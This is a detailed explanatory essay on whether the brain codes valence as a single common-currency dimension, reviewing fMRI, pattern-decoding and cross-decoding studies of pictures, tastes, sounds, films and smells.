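# Is valence a single common-currency dimension in the brain?

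## What it means to call valence one dimension

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Many neuroscientists and philosophers think the brain measures it on one scale, which would let a person compare a taste, a picture, a sum of money and a pain. For example, a woman with a bad knee might be deciding whether to walk to the beach with friends. The walk will hurt, but she will enjoy the swim. To weigh the two, her brain has to represent how bad the pain will be and how good the swim will be in a form that allows comparison. It could place both on a single line from misery to delight. It could also keep separate records of good and bad and compare them only when she has to choose. Or it could follow a rule, such as never walking far on a bad knee, without weighing anything. It can be hard to tell from her behavior which of these her brain is doing.

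### Valence, arousal and salience

"Valence" can mean how pleasant or unpleasant a state feels, or how good or bad the brain represents something as being. *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues, 2016) puts both into one definition. The two usually go together, but a patient can think of a vaccination as good while the needle hurts.

Arousal is how activated or calm a state is, whatever its valence. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) puts depression and contentment at the low end and joy, rage and terror at the high end, so each end includes both pleasant and unpleasant states. Valence and arousal are harder to separate in the laboratory because, as Lindquist and colleagues point out, most of the material researchers use to make people feel good or bad also changes their arousal. Researchers also use "arousal" for attention, intensity of feeling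 and bodily activation, and measures of these tend not to correlate.

Salience, or affective intensity, is |*v*|, the absolute value of valence *v*. On a scale from −10 to +10, a burn at −8 and a lottery win at +8 both have a salience of 8. Salience also differs from arousal, since deep contentment can be strongly pleasant but calm.

Value (*v*) and salience (|*v*|) are the same number whenever *v* is positive, so an experimenter who offers only rewards cannot tell whether a region that responds more to larger ones tracks value or salience. The remedy in *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (2022) is to use rewards and punishments in the same task. Activity that tracks value rises for rewards and falls for punishments, while activity that tracks salience rises for both and forms a U when plotted against people's ratings.

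### Five claims

People who say that valence is one dimension in the brain may mean any of five things:

- The supramodality claim: the same neural code carries valence whichever sense it comes from.
- The bipolarity claim: pleasant and unpleasant are opposite ends of one code, not two separate quantities.
- The currency claim: the brain converts unlike goods and harms into one quantity, which settles choices between them.
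- The single-process claim: the same quantity underlies enjoying a thing, wanting it and learning about it.
- The shared-feeling claim: all pleasant experiences have one felt quality in common, and so do all unpleasant ones.

Lindquist and colleagues trace the bipolarity claim to the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who did not accept all the other claims. In *Outlines of Psychology* (1897), Wundt described three "chief directions" of feeling: pleasurable to unpleasurable, arousing to subduing, and strain to relaxation. Each runs between opposites through a neutral middle. A sweet taste that grows stronger passes gradually from agreeable to disagreeable. But Wundt rejected a shared feeling, calling it "entirely untenable" that the unpleasantness of a toothache, an intellectual failure and a tragedy should be identical. He used "pleasurable" as a collective name for an endless number of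 different feelings. He leaned towards supramodality, guessing from the uniform way feelings alter the pulse that a single region of the cortex serves the feelings of all the senses.

That combination is coherent, and so are many others. An animal could have one signal for good and another for bad, each taking input from every sense. Its code would be supramodal but not bipolar. If an animal instead had a separate signal for each sense, each ranging from bad through neutral to good, every code would be bipolar but none would be supramodal.

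Neither a common currency nor a shared feeling requires the other. A creature could give every option a number and pick the highest, even if its pleasures felt nothing like one another. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, thinks that in humans the taste of ice cream produces a very different affective state from a pleasant touch. Two very different states could still share an ingredient, so this does not refute the shared-feeling claim. A creature whose pleasures all had the same warm glow might choose by a fixed order, with safety before food and food before company, and never trade one for another.

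An animal could use one quantity to choose between options and a different quantity to determine how much it enjoys them, so that it works hardest for things it does not much like. The single-process claim would be false of this animal, even though it has a common currency for choice. Another animal could have one quantity that governs enjoying, wanting and learning for food, and a separate quantity that does the same for warmth, but no common currency for comparing food with warmth.

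Writers on valence sometimes move from the claim that pleasant experiences share a feeling to the claim that valence is a common currency, without marking the step. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* summarises an earlier argument by Carruthers that if experiences are pleasant in the same way, people can use their valence to choose among them. This argument shows at most that a shared feeling would be enough for a currency, and leaves open whether a chooser needs that feeling. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends the currency claim at length but sets felt pleasure and pain aside, on the ground that value's main function is to select among options.

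### Axis, scale and currency

The terms "axis", "common scale" and "common currency" stand for different arrangements, though they suggest much the same picture. Suppose the swim gives the woman with the bad knee 7 units of pleasure and the walk causes her 4 units of pain.

If valence is a single axis, her brain represents the outing as one point, 7 − 4 = +3, without keeping the separate values for pleasure and pain. An outing with 3 units of pleasure and no pain has the same point, and an experience that is intensely good and equally bad is at zero, next to a dull one.

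On a common scale, her brain keeps the 7 and the 4 separate, but the two quantities cover comparable ranges, so it can register that 7 is more than 4. Carruthers thinks this may describe valence better than "common currency" does, because he reads the evidence as showing that largely distinct brain networks handle positive and negative valence. Rolls (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, also uses the phrase "common scale", but to distinguish one reward from another rather than good from bad. He argues that rewards need a common scale so that the brain can compare them, but that the brain must still represent the specific reward to guide the right action. A thirsty animal that knows only that something nearby is worth 7 does not know whether to head for the river or the fruit tree.

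Sripada defines a common currency as a single continuous dimension on which every option is placed according to its overall expected goodness or badness. The dimension must represent magnitudes, or at least the sizes of the differences between options. Ranking the beach above the sofa is not enough, because a ranking omits how much better the beach is. The definition allows the brain to keep an option's good and bad parts separate. For example, the brain could hold a goodness of 7 and a badness of 4 in separate places and compute the net value of +3 only at the moment of choice. The common-currency claim would then be true even though the brain's underlying code was not bipolar.

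We often can't tell from choices alone whether the brain uses a common currency or only a common scale, so we have to look at the brain itself. Suppose the woman's alternative to the beach is an afternoon with a book, worth 3 units of pleasure and no pain. With a currency, she compares +3 for the beach with +3 for the book and is indifferent. With only a common scale, she can compare the beach's extra pleasure (7 − 3 = 4) with its extra pain (4 − 0 = 4). She is again indifferent, although her brain never formed a total for either option.

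### Looking for valence in the brain

Five regions matter most. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, where imaging researchers reported the best-known valence code shared by several senses. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is the lower middle part of the frontal lobe and overlaps the inner OFC. Its activity tracks subjective value, which is how much an option is worth to the chooser, as researchers infer it from choices or bids. The amygdala is a small cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe, and Carruthers assigns it mostly to negative valence. The insula is a sheet of cortex in the fold between the temporal and frontal lobes, and he assigns its front part also mostly to negative valence. The ventral striatum lies beneath the cortex, near the base of the forebrain, and in his sketch it belongs to positive valence.

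He admits that the sketch is a huge simplification. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* (2014) cites studies in which the striatum is involved in aversive processing, and some evidence that the amygdala and insula respond to rewards.

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures oxygen in the blood, not the firing of neurons. When neurons in a brain area become more active, they use more oxygen, and blood flow usually rises by more than is needed to replace it. Haemoglobin without oxygen disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and weakens the signal, so the signal rises as fresh blood washes that haemoglobin out. The scanner records the signal for each voxel, a small block of tissue that contains many thousands of neurons.

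The BOLD signal tracks brain activity less closely than researchers long assumed. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) found that in about 40% of the voxels whose signal changed significantly during mental tasks, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. Decreases in the signal were especially hard to interpret. This makes the bipolarity claim harder to test, since one natural prediction of it is that the signal rises for pleasant things and falls for unpleasant ones.

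A second difficulty is that averaging activity over a region can hide its response to valence. Suppose a pleasant picture evokes activity levels of 3, 1, 3, 1 in a region's four voxels and an unpleasant one evokes 1, 3, 1, 3. Both average 2, so a researcher who looks only at averages will conclude that the region is insensitive to valence, even though the multivoxel pattern (the levels across the four voxels) distinguishes the pictures perfectly. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, describe the main advantage of pattern methods as their use of spatial information that averaging obscures. Pattern methods can still miss differences within a voxel, because each voxel's activity is itself an average. *Attentional Modulation of Brain Responses to Primary Appetitive and Aversive Stimuli* (2015) raises the possibility that an apparent salience response in the striatum comes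 from a mixture of neighbouring cells, some responsive to rewards and others to punishments.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a way of comparing such patterns. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps. The researcher records a pattern for each item and computes how dissimilar each pair of patterns is, commonly as one minus their correlation. She then checks how well these distances match the ones a hypothesis predicts.

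Suppose that people rate a piece of chocolate and a photograph of a sunset at +6 and a spoonful of bitter medicine at −6. The brain data in the last column are invented.

| Pair | Distance if the region codes valence | Distance if it codes the sense | Distance if it codes salience | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate and sunset | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chocolate and medicine | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
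| Sunset and medicine | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The two pleasant items evoke the most similar patterns, although one is a taste and the other a picture, which is consistent with a valence code. If the region coded which sense was stimulated, the two tastes would evoke the most similar patterns. If it coded only salience, all three items would evoke the same pattern, since they are equally intense. The columns use different units, but this is not a problem because Nili and colleagues recommend comparing only the rank order of the distances.

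However, the rank order of the distances can leave the bipolarity claim open. If a neutral item rated 0 replaces the sunset, the chocolate and the medicine lie 12 apart on a single axis, and each lies 6 from the neutral item. If good and bad had separate scales at right angles, the chocolate and the medicine would lie √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5, apart. They are the most distant pair in both cases, so the order is the same. To tell one axis from two, a researcher needs items with many different ratings, or distances that can be trusted as magnitudes.

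Cross-decoding is a more direct test of whether two kinds of item share a code. A researcher trains a classifier, a program that sorts brain patterns into classes, to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant pictures, then tests it on patterns evoked by tastes. If it sorts the tastes better than chance, the codes for pictures and tastes have something in common. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, explain that a region may respond to both kinds of item, and a classifier may even succeed within each kind, when separate but intermingled groups of neurons encode the two kinds. Training on one kind and testing on the other guards against mistaking this for a shared code, but a difference in salience can still produce a positive result. If the unpleasant pictures and tastes were both more intense than the pleasant ones, a classifier could learn to separate strong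 from weak pictures and then sort the tastes the same way, even in a region with no code for valence.

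## Whether one brain code serves all the senses

Several brain regions respond to emotional material from more than one sense. Satpute, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *Involvement of Sensory Regions in Affective Experience*, pooled imaging studies that compared emotional stimuli with matched neutral ones in sight, hearing, smell, taste and bodily sensation. The amygdala, the front of the insula and parts of the OFC responded consistently for two or more senses. *Emotional pictures and sounds* (2014), a review of work on sight and hearing, lists much the same regions.

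This evidence for the supramodality claim is weaker than it looks. Delicious and foul smells both differ from a neutral smell in salience, so a region that tracks only salience would pass the test. Different senses could also use the same region without sharing a code, so researchers have to compare activity patterns across senses.

### Pictures and tastes

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals* (Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues, 2014). The researchers scanned 16 people while showing each of them 128 pictures for three seconds each. The participants rated every picture from 1 to 7 for positivity and, separately, for negativity. In the same session, the researchers dripped sweet, sour, salty, bitter and tasteless liquids into the participants' mouths, 20 times each, and asked for the same two ratings. Before the scan,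 each participant sampled several concentrations of each taste so that the researchers could choose sweet, sour, salty and bitter liquids that seemed equally strong to that person. This made it less likely that a difference in strength would be mistaken for a difference in valence.

The researchers first looked at average activity. About 76% of the valence-sensitive parts of the OFC responded to both positivity and negativity, and in the medial OFC and the vmPFC activity rose steadily as either rating increased. A signal for arousal or salience would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of cells that respond to good things and cells that respond to bad things, which other researchers had found in monkeys.

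The patterns did distinguish pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones. Chikazoe and colleagues compared the patterns for all 8,128 pairs of pictures, after removing differences in average activity. In the OFC, the closer two pictures were in valence, the more similar their patterns were. Patterns in the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects, mainly distinguished animate from inanimate things but also carried some information about valence.

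They then compared tastes with tastes, and pictures with tastes. Only the last comparison directly tests supramodality. The table gives the *t* value for each comparison, the average effect across the 16 participants divided by its standard error. A high value means the effect was consistent from person to person.

| Comparison | OFC | Ventral temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with pictures | 7.6 | 5.0 |
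| Tastes with tastes | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Pictures with tastes | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Every value except the 0.5 is statistically significant. The ventral temporal cortex therefore had information about the valence of both pictures and tastes, but the patterns for the two did not correspond. Testing each sense separately would not have shown this difference between the two regions.

A finer search, which moved a cube of about one cubic centimetre through the brain, found shared patterns in the medial and lateral OFC, the vmPFC and the midcingulate cortex (on the inner surface of each hemisphere). It also found patterns specific to one sense. The lower front part of the insula and the back of the OFC carried valence only for tastes, and neighbouring patches of the ventral temporal cortex carried it for either pictures or tastes, but not both. The experiment usually cited for a single valence code therefore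 found several codes, one of which was shared. Chikazoe and colleagues suggest that the sense-specific codes may let the brain weight features differently when it forms an overall judgement.

They also tested whether the code was similar from one person to the next, by using other participants' brain patterns to predict how a given person's brain would represent items of a given valence. Chance accuracy was 50%. With OFC patterns, accuracy was 55.6% for pictures, 54.2% when other people's responses to pictures were used to predict a person's responses to tastes, and 54.6% in the reverse direction. Accuracy was much higher, at 80.1%, for a different task, which used ventral temporal cortex patterns to identify the picture a person was looking at.

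An accuracy of 54% is only about four percentage points better than guessing, which is too low to tell how much a person is enjoying a drink. But the effect was quite consistent across participants, with a *t* value of 5.8 for predictions from pictures to tastes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The neurons themselves could still carry a lot of information about valence, since fMRI blurs their activity together and brains differ in their fine layout.

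The experiment shows that some of the OFC's information about valence is common to sight and taste, but how much is unclear. The drop from 7.6 for pictures alone to 3.0 for pictures with tastes could mean that the code is only partly shared. But it may just reflect weaker data from the tastes, which reached only 2.9 on their own.

The participants' task is a bigger worry. They knew they would rate each picture and liquid on the same two scales, so they may have begun to judge each one while the scanner was recording their response. In that case, the pictures and tastes might share a pattern because the participants were evaluating both, and the pattern might be absent when people simply look or drink.

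Chikazoe and colleagues also tested only sight and taste, not smell, hearing, touch or pain. For touch, there is some evidence against a shared code in the vmPFC. *Decomposing Neural Representational Patterns of Discriminatory and Hedonic Information during Somatosensory Stimulation* (2023) compared pleasant and unpleasant touch and found opposing patterns in the amygdala, but not in the vmPFC, the insula or the anterior cingulate cortex. One failure to find a pattern is weak evidence that it does not exist, but it is a reason not to extend the result for pictures and tastes to every sense. There is more support for a shared code that includes hearing. In studies of choice, *Common Sense in Choice* and *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* (2024) both report frontal value codes that sights and sounds share.

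### Pictures and sounds

In the same year, Shinkareva, Wang and colleagues (2014) looked for a shared valence code and did not find one. In *Representations of modality-specific affective processing for visual and auditory stimuli*, they scanned people who saw positive and negative pictures and heard positive and negative sounds. Brain activity differed between positive and negative pictures, and between positive and negative sounds, but the researchers detected no sensitivity to valence common to both. When they reduced the data to a few dimensions, the valence of pictures and sounds fell on separate ones.

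The two results may be compatible, because Shinkareva and colleagues analysed the whole brain together. If 1,000 voxels in the OFC shared a valence code between the senses and 10,000 voxels elsewhere had a separate code for each sense, a test that pooled all 11,000 would mostly reflect the separate codes and could easily miss the shared one. Chikazoe and colleagues' data fit this pattern, since the ventral temporal cortex showed no correspondence between pictures and tastes. Shinkareva and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that most of the brain's response to valence depends on the sense involved, but much weaker evidence about whether one small region has a shared code.

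The tasks differed too. Shinkareva and colleagues studied "incidental affective processing", in which the task did not require participants to attend to the valence of the pictures and sounds. *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions* (2023) also found no emotion code that held across its three types of stimulus, and it notes that earlier studies with positive results had asked participants to label the emotion they perceived. If this explains the disagreement, the brain may produce a shared code only when a person has to evaluate things, rather than whenever it registers them. Such a code could still help someone choose between a swim and a book, but it would do less to explain what makes all pleasant experiences pleasant.

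Valence can be detected in brain activity even when people are not asked to rate their feelings. Shinkareva and colleagues found it within each sense, and the same group later found it using both senses at once. For the later experiment, *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2016) scanned 11 people as they watched 32 five-second clips, such as children laughing and running around a playground, four times each. Participants only had to look at a cross in the middle of the screen. The researchers could identify the valence of individual clips from brain activity, both within a person and across people, after statistically controlling for features such as brightness, motion and loudness. However, every clip had both pictures and sound, so a classifier could succeed by using a visual code, an auditory code or some of each. The experiment therefore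 cannot show whether the senses share a code.

A cleaner test would present the same people with pictures and tastes twice, once while they rated them and once while they did an unrelated task, and would analyse the OFC separately from the rest of the brain. If the patterns for pictures and tastes matched only during the rating task, the shared code would reflect the act of evaluating.

Researchers also know less about pleasant experiences than about unpleasant ones. Savalia, Martin and colleagues (2025) note that there is evidence of both shared and specific codes for negative experiences, but that nobody knows whether positive experiences are coded the same way. They scanned 53 young adults during four kinds of pleasant experience: winning money, watching social media clips, listening to music and recalling happy memories. These differ in much more than the sense involved, and a happy memory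 does not come through any sense, so a code that covered all four would be more general than one shared by pictures and tastes.

### Blind and deaf people following a film

Even a code that works for both sight and hearing might be visual, because someone who hears a scream may picture the screamer's face, and her brain may respond to that imagined face. Lettieri, Handjaras and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem in *Abstract, modality-specific and experience-dependent coding of affect in the human brain* by including people blind or deaf from birth, who rely less on imagery from the missing sense.

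The researchers cut the live-action film *101 Dalmatians* to about an hour and made three versions: one with pictures and sound, one with sound only and one with pictures only. They added a narrator to the soundtrack and subtitles to the pictures. They scanned five groups: ten sighted and hearing people for each version, eleven congenitally blind people who listened to the soundtrack, and nine congenitally deaf people who watched the silent film. All 50 only had to lie still and enjoy the film, so a rating task cannot explain the results.

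The emotion ratings came from 124 other people, all sighted and hearing. Half of them marked which of 15 emotions they were feeling at each moment, such as amusement, fear or contempt. The other half moved a valence score up and down between −100 and +100. Lettieri and colleagues could then look for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with the emotions that people typically felt at each point in the film.

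The 15 emotion categories predicted activity in the vmPFC and the lateral OFC in all five groups. In the vmPFC, the fit also did not seem to depend on what kind of person was following the film or how they followed it. A classifier used maps of how well the emotion categories fitted each person's brain to predict which group the person belonged to. It was right about 30% of the time, against 20% by chance, and it never selected voxels from the vmPFC. But the categories significantly predicted activity averaged over the vmPFC in only 28 of the 50 participants.

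To test for valence, the researchers built a model that predicted valence ratings from brain activity in one group, then applied it to each of the other groups. In the left posterior superior temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, its predictions held for every pair of groups. In the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC, they held among four of the groups but failed whenever the pair included the sighted people who only listened. Lettieri and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC has a supramodal code for emotion categories but not for valence, and that the left superior temporal region has the one for valence. They suspect that sighted listeners pictured the scenes, and that this changed how the prefrontal cortex represented valence.

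The conclusion about the vmPFC seems too strong. The blind participants only heard the film and the deaf participants only saw it, yet a model of prefrontal activity from one group predicted valence in the other. A valence code shared by sight and hearing would explain this well. The evidence against such a code comes from one group of ten people, and a nonsignificant prediction in so small a group does not show that their code was different.

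Emotion categories are also hard to separate from valence. Lettieri and colleagues found that the largest source of variation in the category ratings over the film was a contrast between positive and negative emotions. This contrast accounted for 36% to 44% of the variance, depending on the version, and closely followed the separate valence ratings. A region that tracked only valence would therefore fit the category ratings fairly well.

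Categories have independent support, however. Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2026), in *The neural representation of visually evoked emotion is high-dimensional, categorical, and distributed*, cite a study of responses to 2,185 videos in which categories organised people's reports of their feelings better than valence did. Fear and disgust are both unpleasant, but people describe them as quite different experiences, and a brain region that represents emotions in detail would have to distinguish them. Such a region could still contain a valence code, just as a map of a country shows how far north each town is.

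The supramodal code in the temporal lobe may reflect arousal rather than valence. *Stimulus arousal drives amygdalar responses to emotional expressions across sensory modalities* (2020) found that the posterior superior temporal sulcus, which lies in the same area, responded to arousal in both facial and vocal expressions. The frightening scenes in *101 Dalmatians* may well be both more unpleasant and more arousing than the rest. Lettieri and colleagues did not collect moment-by-moment ratings of arousal, so their model could have learned to detect exciting scenes in one group and then detected them in the next. They also had no ratings from blind or deaf people, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so the analysis assumes that these participants found the same moments pleasant and unpleasant as the sighted and hearing raters did.

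### Feeling valence and knowing about it

A person can see a photograph of a stranger's funeral and know that it is a sad occasion without feeling sad. If her OFC pattern resembles the one that a bitter taste evokes, the pattern could represent how she feels or her knowledge that funerals and bitter tastes are both bad. One would expect such knowledge to have an abstract code, since people can classify almost anything as good or bad without being moved by it.

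*Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026) is the clearest example of a code that may be only for knowledge. Ma and Kragel tested whether the vmPFC represents emotions on a grid-like map with valence along one axis and arousal along the other. An earlier study of theirs had found map-like information about emotions in the vmPFC and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory (described in Emory University, 2026).

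The idea comes from grid cells, neurons that help rodents keep track of where they are. As the animal moves, each grid cell fires at regularly spaced points that form a lattice of triangles. The lattice looks the same when rotated by 60 degrees, so the combined activity of many grid cells should depend on the direction of travel and repeat every 60 degrees. Researchers have found this sixfold pattern in human fMRI when people navigate real spaces and when they think about abstract ones.

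Ma and Kragel had 18 people watch a face change from one expression to another, or read two phrases in succession. Each trial was a move across the map. The direction of the move is the angle whose tangent is the change in arousal divided by the change in valence, so a face that becomes 3 units more pleasant and 3 units more aroused moves at 45 degrees. After each trial, the participants judged whether valence or arousal had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and they did not know until then which of the two they would have to judge. After the scan, they rated all the faces and phrases, and the researchers used the average ratings to place each item on the map.

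In the vmPFC, patterns were more similar for moves that lined up with the same lattice than for moves 30 degrees off it (average correlations of 0.080 and 0.073). The difference is tiny but fairly consistent across participants, and the researchers found no such effect for rhythms that repeat three, four, five, seven or eight times in a full circle. They did not find the sixfold rhythm in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are best established, although the scanner's signal was poor there.

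The lattice orientation estimated from faces also predicted the pattern for phrases, and vice versa. With an alternative map derived from ratings of emotion categories, prediction worked only from phrases to faces. Ma and Kragel describe the findings as generalisation across modalities, but participants saw the faces and read the phrases, so both were visual. The result supports a code that is independent of format, but it does not show whether the code is the same across the senses.

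The sixfold rhythm also does not show that the vmPFC represents how good anything is. A move from a frightened face to a happy one and the reverse move differ in direction by 180 degrees, a multiple of 60, so both line up equally well with the lattice. The rhythm is therefore the same whether things are getting better or worse. A map can have valence as one of its axes without the brain treating either end as desirable.

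Other features of the study suggest knowledge more than feeling. The participants judged expressions and phrases, which they could do without feeling anything. The strength of the sixfold rhythm did not depend detectably on whether their judgements agreed with the ratings. The group's average ratings also captured vmPFC activity better than each person's own ratings did. If the map recorded what each participant felt, her own ratings should do better. Ma and Kragel warn against reading much into this difference, because one person's ratings are noisier than an average. They present their result as a finding about emotion knowledge, which seems right.

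Chikazoe and colleagues more plausibly measured feeling, because they used each participant's own ratings and a bitter liquid in the mouth is unpleasant in a way that the word "bitter" is not. But their participants could also recognise that the liquid was bad, and the paper describes the ratings sometimes as reports of the participants' own affect and sometimes as ratings of the picture or liquid. These could differ, especially for pictures. The film study is harder to classify. People who are enjoying a film probably do feel something, but Lettieri and colleagues compared viewers' brain activity with other people's feelings, so the match could come from understanding which events in the story were good or bad for the puppies.

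Researchers could try to separate the two by changing how pleasant something feels while leaving most of what the person knows about it unchanged. They could train a classifier on pleasant and unpleasant pictures, then apply it to the taste of chocolate before and after the participant had eaten so much that she no longer enjoyed it. She would still know that chocolate is sweet and that most people like it. If the OFC pattern moved towards the unpleasant side, it would reflect more than her general knowledge of chocolate, though it might still reflect her knowledge that she had had enough.

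## Whether pleasant and unpleasant are opposite ends of one brain code

Even if the OFC uses the same code for the valence of pictures and tastes, pleasant and unpleasant need not be opposite ends of it. Lindquist and colleagues compare three hypotheses. The bipolarity hypothesis is that the activity of some brain system steadily rises or falls as a person's state goes from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant. The bivalence hypothesis is that one system responds to pleasant things and an independent system responds to unpleasant things. They favour the third, the "affective workspace" hypothesis, in which a single flexible set of regions serves both. The same patch of tissue might help to represent the pleasure of meeting a friend at one time and the misery of a toothache at another.

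### What 397 imaging studies have in common

Lindquist and colleagues tested the hypotheses against 397 brain-imaging studies published between 1993 and 2011, with 6,827 participants. These studies used pictures, films, faces, smells and other emotional material, and compared brain activity for pleasant, unpleasant and neutral items. Lindquist and colleagues left out studies of reward and loss because they think the motivation to seek rewards differs from pleasure. For each point in the brain, they calculated the share of comparisons that showed increased activity nearby.

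The amygdala, the front of the insula, the lateral OFC, the ventral striatum and several other regions responded more often to both pleasant and unpleasant material than to neutral material. No point in the brain responded to only one of the two kinds, although the bivalence hypothesis predicts that such points exist. The amygdala was among the most consistent regions, but it appeared in only about a fifth to a quarter of the comparisons of either kind. The left amygdala and the front of the left insula responded to both kinds, but more to unpleasant material.

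Only one area behaved roughly as the bipolarity hypothesis predicts. If pleasant and unpleasant are opposites, a pleasant item should differ more from an unpleasant one than from a neutral one. Part of the vmPFC and the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex fitted this prediction, appearing more often in comparisons of pleasant with unpleasant items than in comparisons of pleasant with neutral items. Lindquist and colleagues also trained a classifier to use the locations of activity across the whole brain to predict whether a comparison involved pleasant or unpleasant material. It was right 52% of the time, no better than chance. They conclude that there is little evidence for either of the older hypotheses and that most of the results support the workspace hypothesis.

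The case against bipolarity is weaker than the size of the database suggests. If pleasant and unpleasant were opposite ends of one code, activity should fall below its neutral level for either pleasant or unpleasant items. Because studies seldom report such decreases, the database had none, and Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully test the hypothesis. Only 81 of their comparisons were directly between pleasant and unpleasant items, while 365 used a neutral baseline. The classifier used peaks of activity, each enlarged to a 12-millimetre sphere, which erases the fine patterns in which Chikazoe and colleagues found valence.

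The evidence for the workspace is ambiguous in a different way, because regions that respond to both pleasant and unpleasant things may only be tracking arousal or salience. Lindquist and colleagues accept this possibility and cite studies in which people who felt more aroused had more activity in the amygdala and the front of the insula. *Predicting affective valence using cortical hemodynamic signals* reports that classifiers using light-based measurements of blood flow near the brain's surface were good at telling emotional experiences from neutral ones but poor at telling positive from negative. Either a salience signal or intermixed cells for good and bad would produce this result.

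### A test that separates the possibilities

To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to look at how a region's activity pattern changes as pleasant things become more pleasant, and compare this with how it changes as unpleasant things become more unpleasant. Suppose an item has pleasantness *p*, which is positive for pleasant things and negative for unpleasant ones. The pattern it evokes, relative to a neutral item, can be written as

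*x* = *c*·sign(*p*) + *a*·max(*p*, 0) + *b*·max(−*p*, 0)

Here *x*, *a*, *b* and *c* are lists with one number per voxel. The *c* part shows only whether the item is pleasant (+*c*) or unpleasant (−*c*), and its size doesn't depend on how strong the feeling is. The *a* part grows as a pleasant item becomes more pleasant, and the *b* part grows as an unpleasant item becomes more unpleasant.

If *b* = −*a*, the region has a valence axis, because growing unpleasantness changes the pattern in exactly the opposite way from growing pleasantness. If *b* = *a*, both change it in the same way, so the graded part of the code represents salience. If *a* and *b* are at right angles (their voxel-by-voxel products sum to zero), the region has two separate codes.

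For example, suppose a region has three voxels, with *c* = (2, 0, 0) and *a* = (0, 1, 0). An item with a pleasantness of +1 evokes the pattern (2, 1, 0), and an item at +3 evokes (2, 3, 0). The patterns for unpleasant items depend on *b*.

| Code | *b* | Pattern at −1 | Pattern at −3 | Second voxel at −1 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence axis | (0, −1, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) | (−2, −3, 0) | −1, −3 |
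| Salience | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | (−2, 3, 0) | 1, 3 |
| Separate codes | (0, 0, 1) | (−2, 0, 1) | (−2, 0, 3) | 0, 0 |

A decoder trained on the whole range can do well in all three cases by using only the first voxel, which is 2 for every pleasant item and −2 for every unpleasant one. Across the four items, these values correlate at 0.89 with pleasantness, although they don't distinguish mildly pleasant items from extremely pleasant ones. A researcher might easily and wrongly conclude from the 0.89 that the region has a valence axis.

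Cross-decoding between the poles avoids this mistake. The first voxel does not vary among pleasant items, so a decoder trained only on those items has to use the second, which rises with pleasantness. The last column of the table gives the decoder's readings for unpleasant items. With a valence axis, the decoder correctly places −3 below −1, and its predictions correlate positively with pleasantness. With a salience code, it places −3 above −1, and the correlation is negative. With separate codes, its readings do not vary among unpleasant items, so in noisy data the correlation will be close to zero. A region with no information about pleasantness would also produce a correlation near zero, so this result is informative only if decoding works within each pole.

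### Smells

Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026) applied this test to smells in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*. They reanalysed scans of three people in their early twenties, each of whom had spent about 18 hours in the scanner smelling 160 odours over more than 4,300 trials. The participants rated the odours from −10 ("dislike very much") to +10 ("like very much"), and about 42% scored above zero.

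The table gives the average correlation between decoded and actual pleasantness. The piriform cortex is the main cortical area for smell.

| Region | Trained and tested on all odours | Pleasant odours only | Unpleasant odours only | Between the poles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piriform cortex | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.158 | −0.037 |
| Amygdala | 0.103 | 0.059 | 0.174 | −0.025 |
| OFC | 0.145 | 0.190 | 0.211 | −0.068 |
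| vmPFC | 0.113 | 0.155 | 0.162 | −0.034 |

Every value in the first three columns of numbers is statistically significant, so all four regions had some information about how pleasant the pleasant odours were and how unpleasant the unpleasant ones were. Only the OFC's value between the poles differs significantly from zero, and it is negative. Sagar and colleagues conclude that the piriform cortex and amygdala have separate codes for pleasant and unpleasant odours, and that the OFC combines the two into a code for salience. When they divided the lower prefrontal cortex into six parts, only area 11, towards the front of the OFC, was significantly below chance, and no region showed a valence axis.

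The OFC failed this test even though its activity predicted valence across the whole range. The formula allows both results if *c* is large and *b* is similar to *a*. The OFC would then encode whether an odour is good or bad separately from how strongly the person feels about it. Other brain areas could combine the two to recover the odour's valence, even though the OFC had no single dimension running from bad to good.

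But the OFC's salience code would be only partial. If growing pleasantness and growing unpleasantness changed the OFC's pattern in exactly the same way, decoding between the poles should be about as strong as decoding within them but with the opposite sign, at about −0.2. The actual figure is a third of that, so most of the OFC's information about degrees of pleasantness may be specific to one pole.

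The evidence for a difference between regions is also weak. The values for the OFC (−0.068) and the piriform cortex (−0.037) are both below zero, and the gap between them is about what sampling error would produce with some 2,200 trials. The significance tests are based on trials rather than people, so they show that the effect is reliable on average in these three participants, but not how common it is in the population. The result for area 11 (*p* = 0.012) would not be significant after a simple correction for testing six areas.

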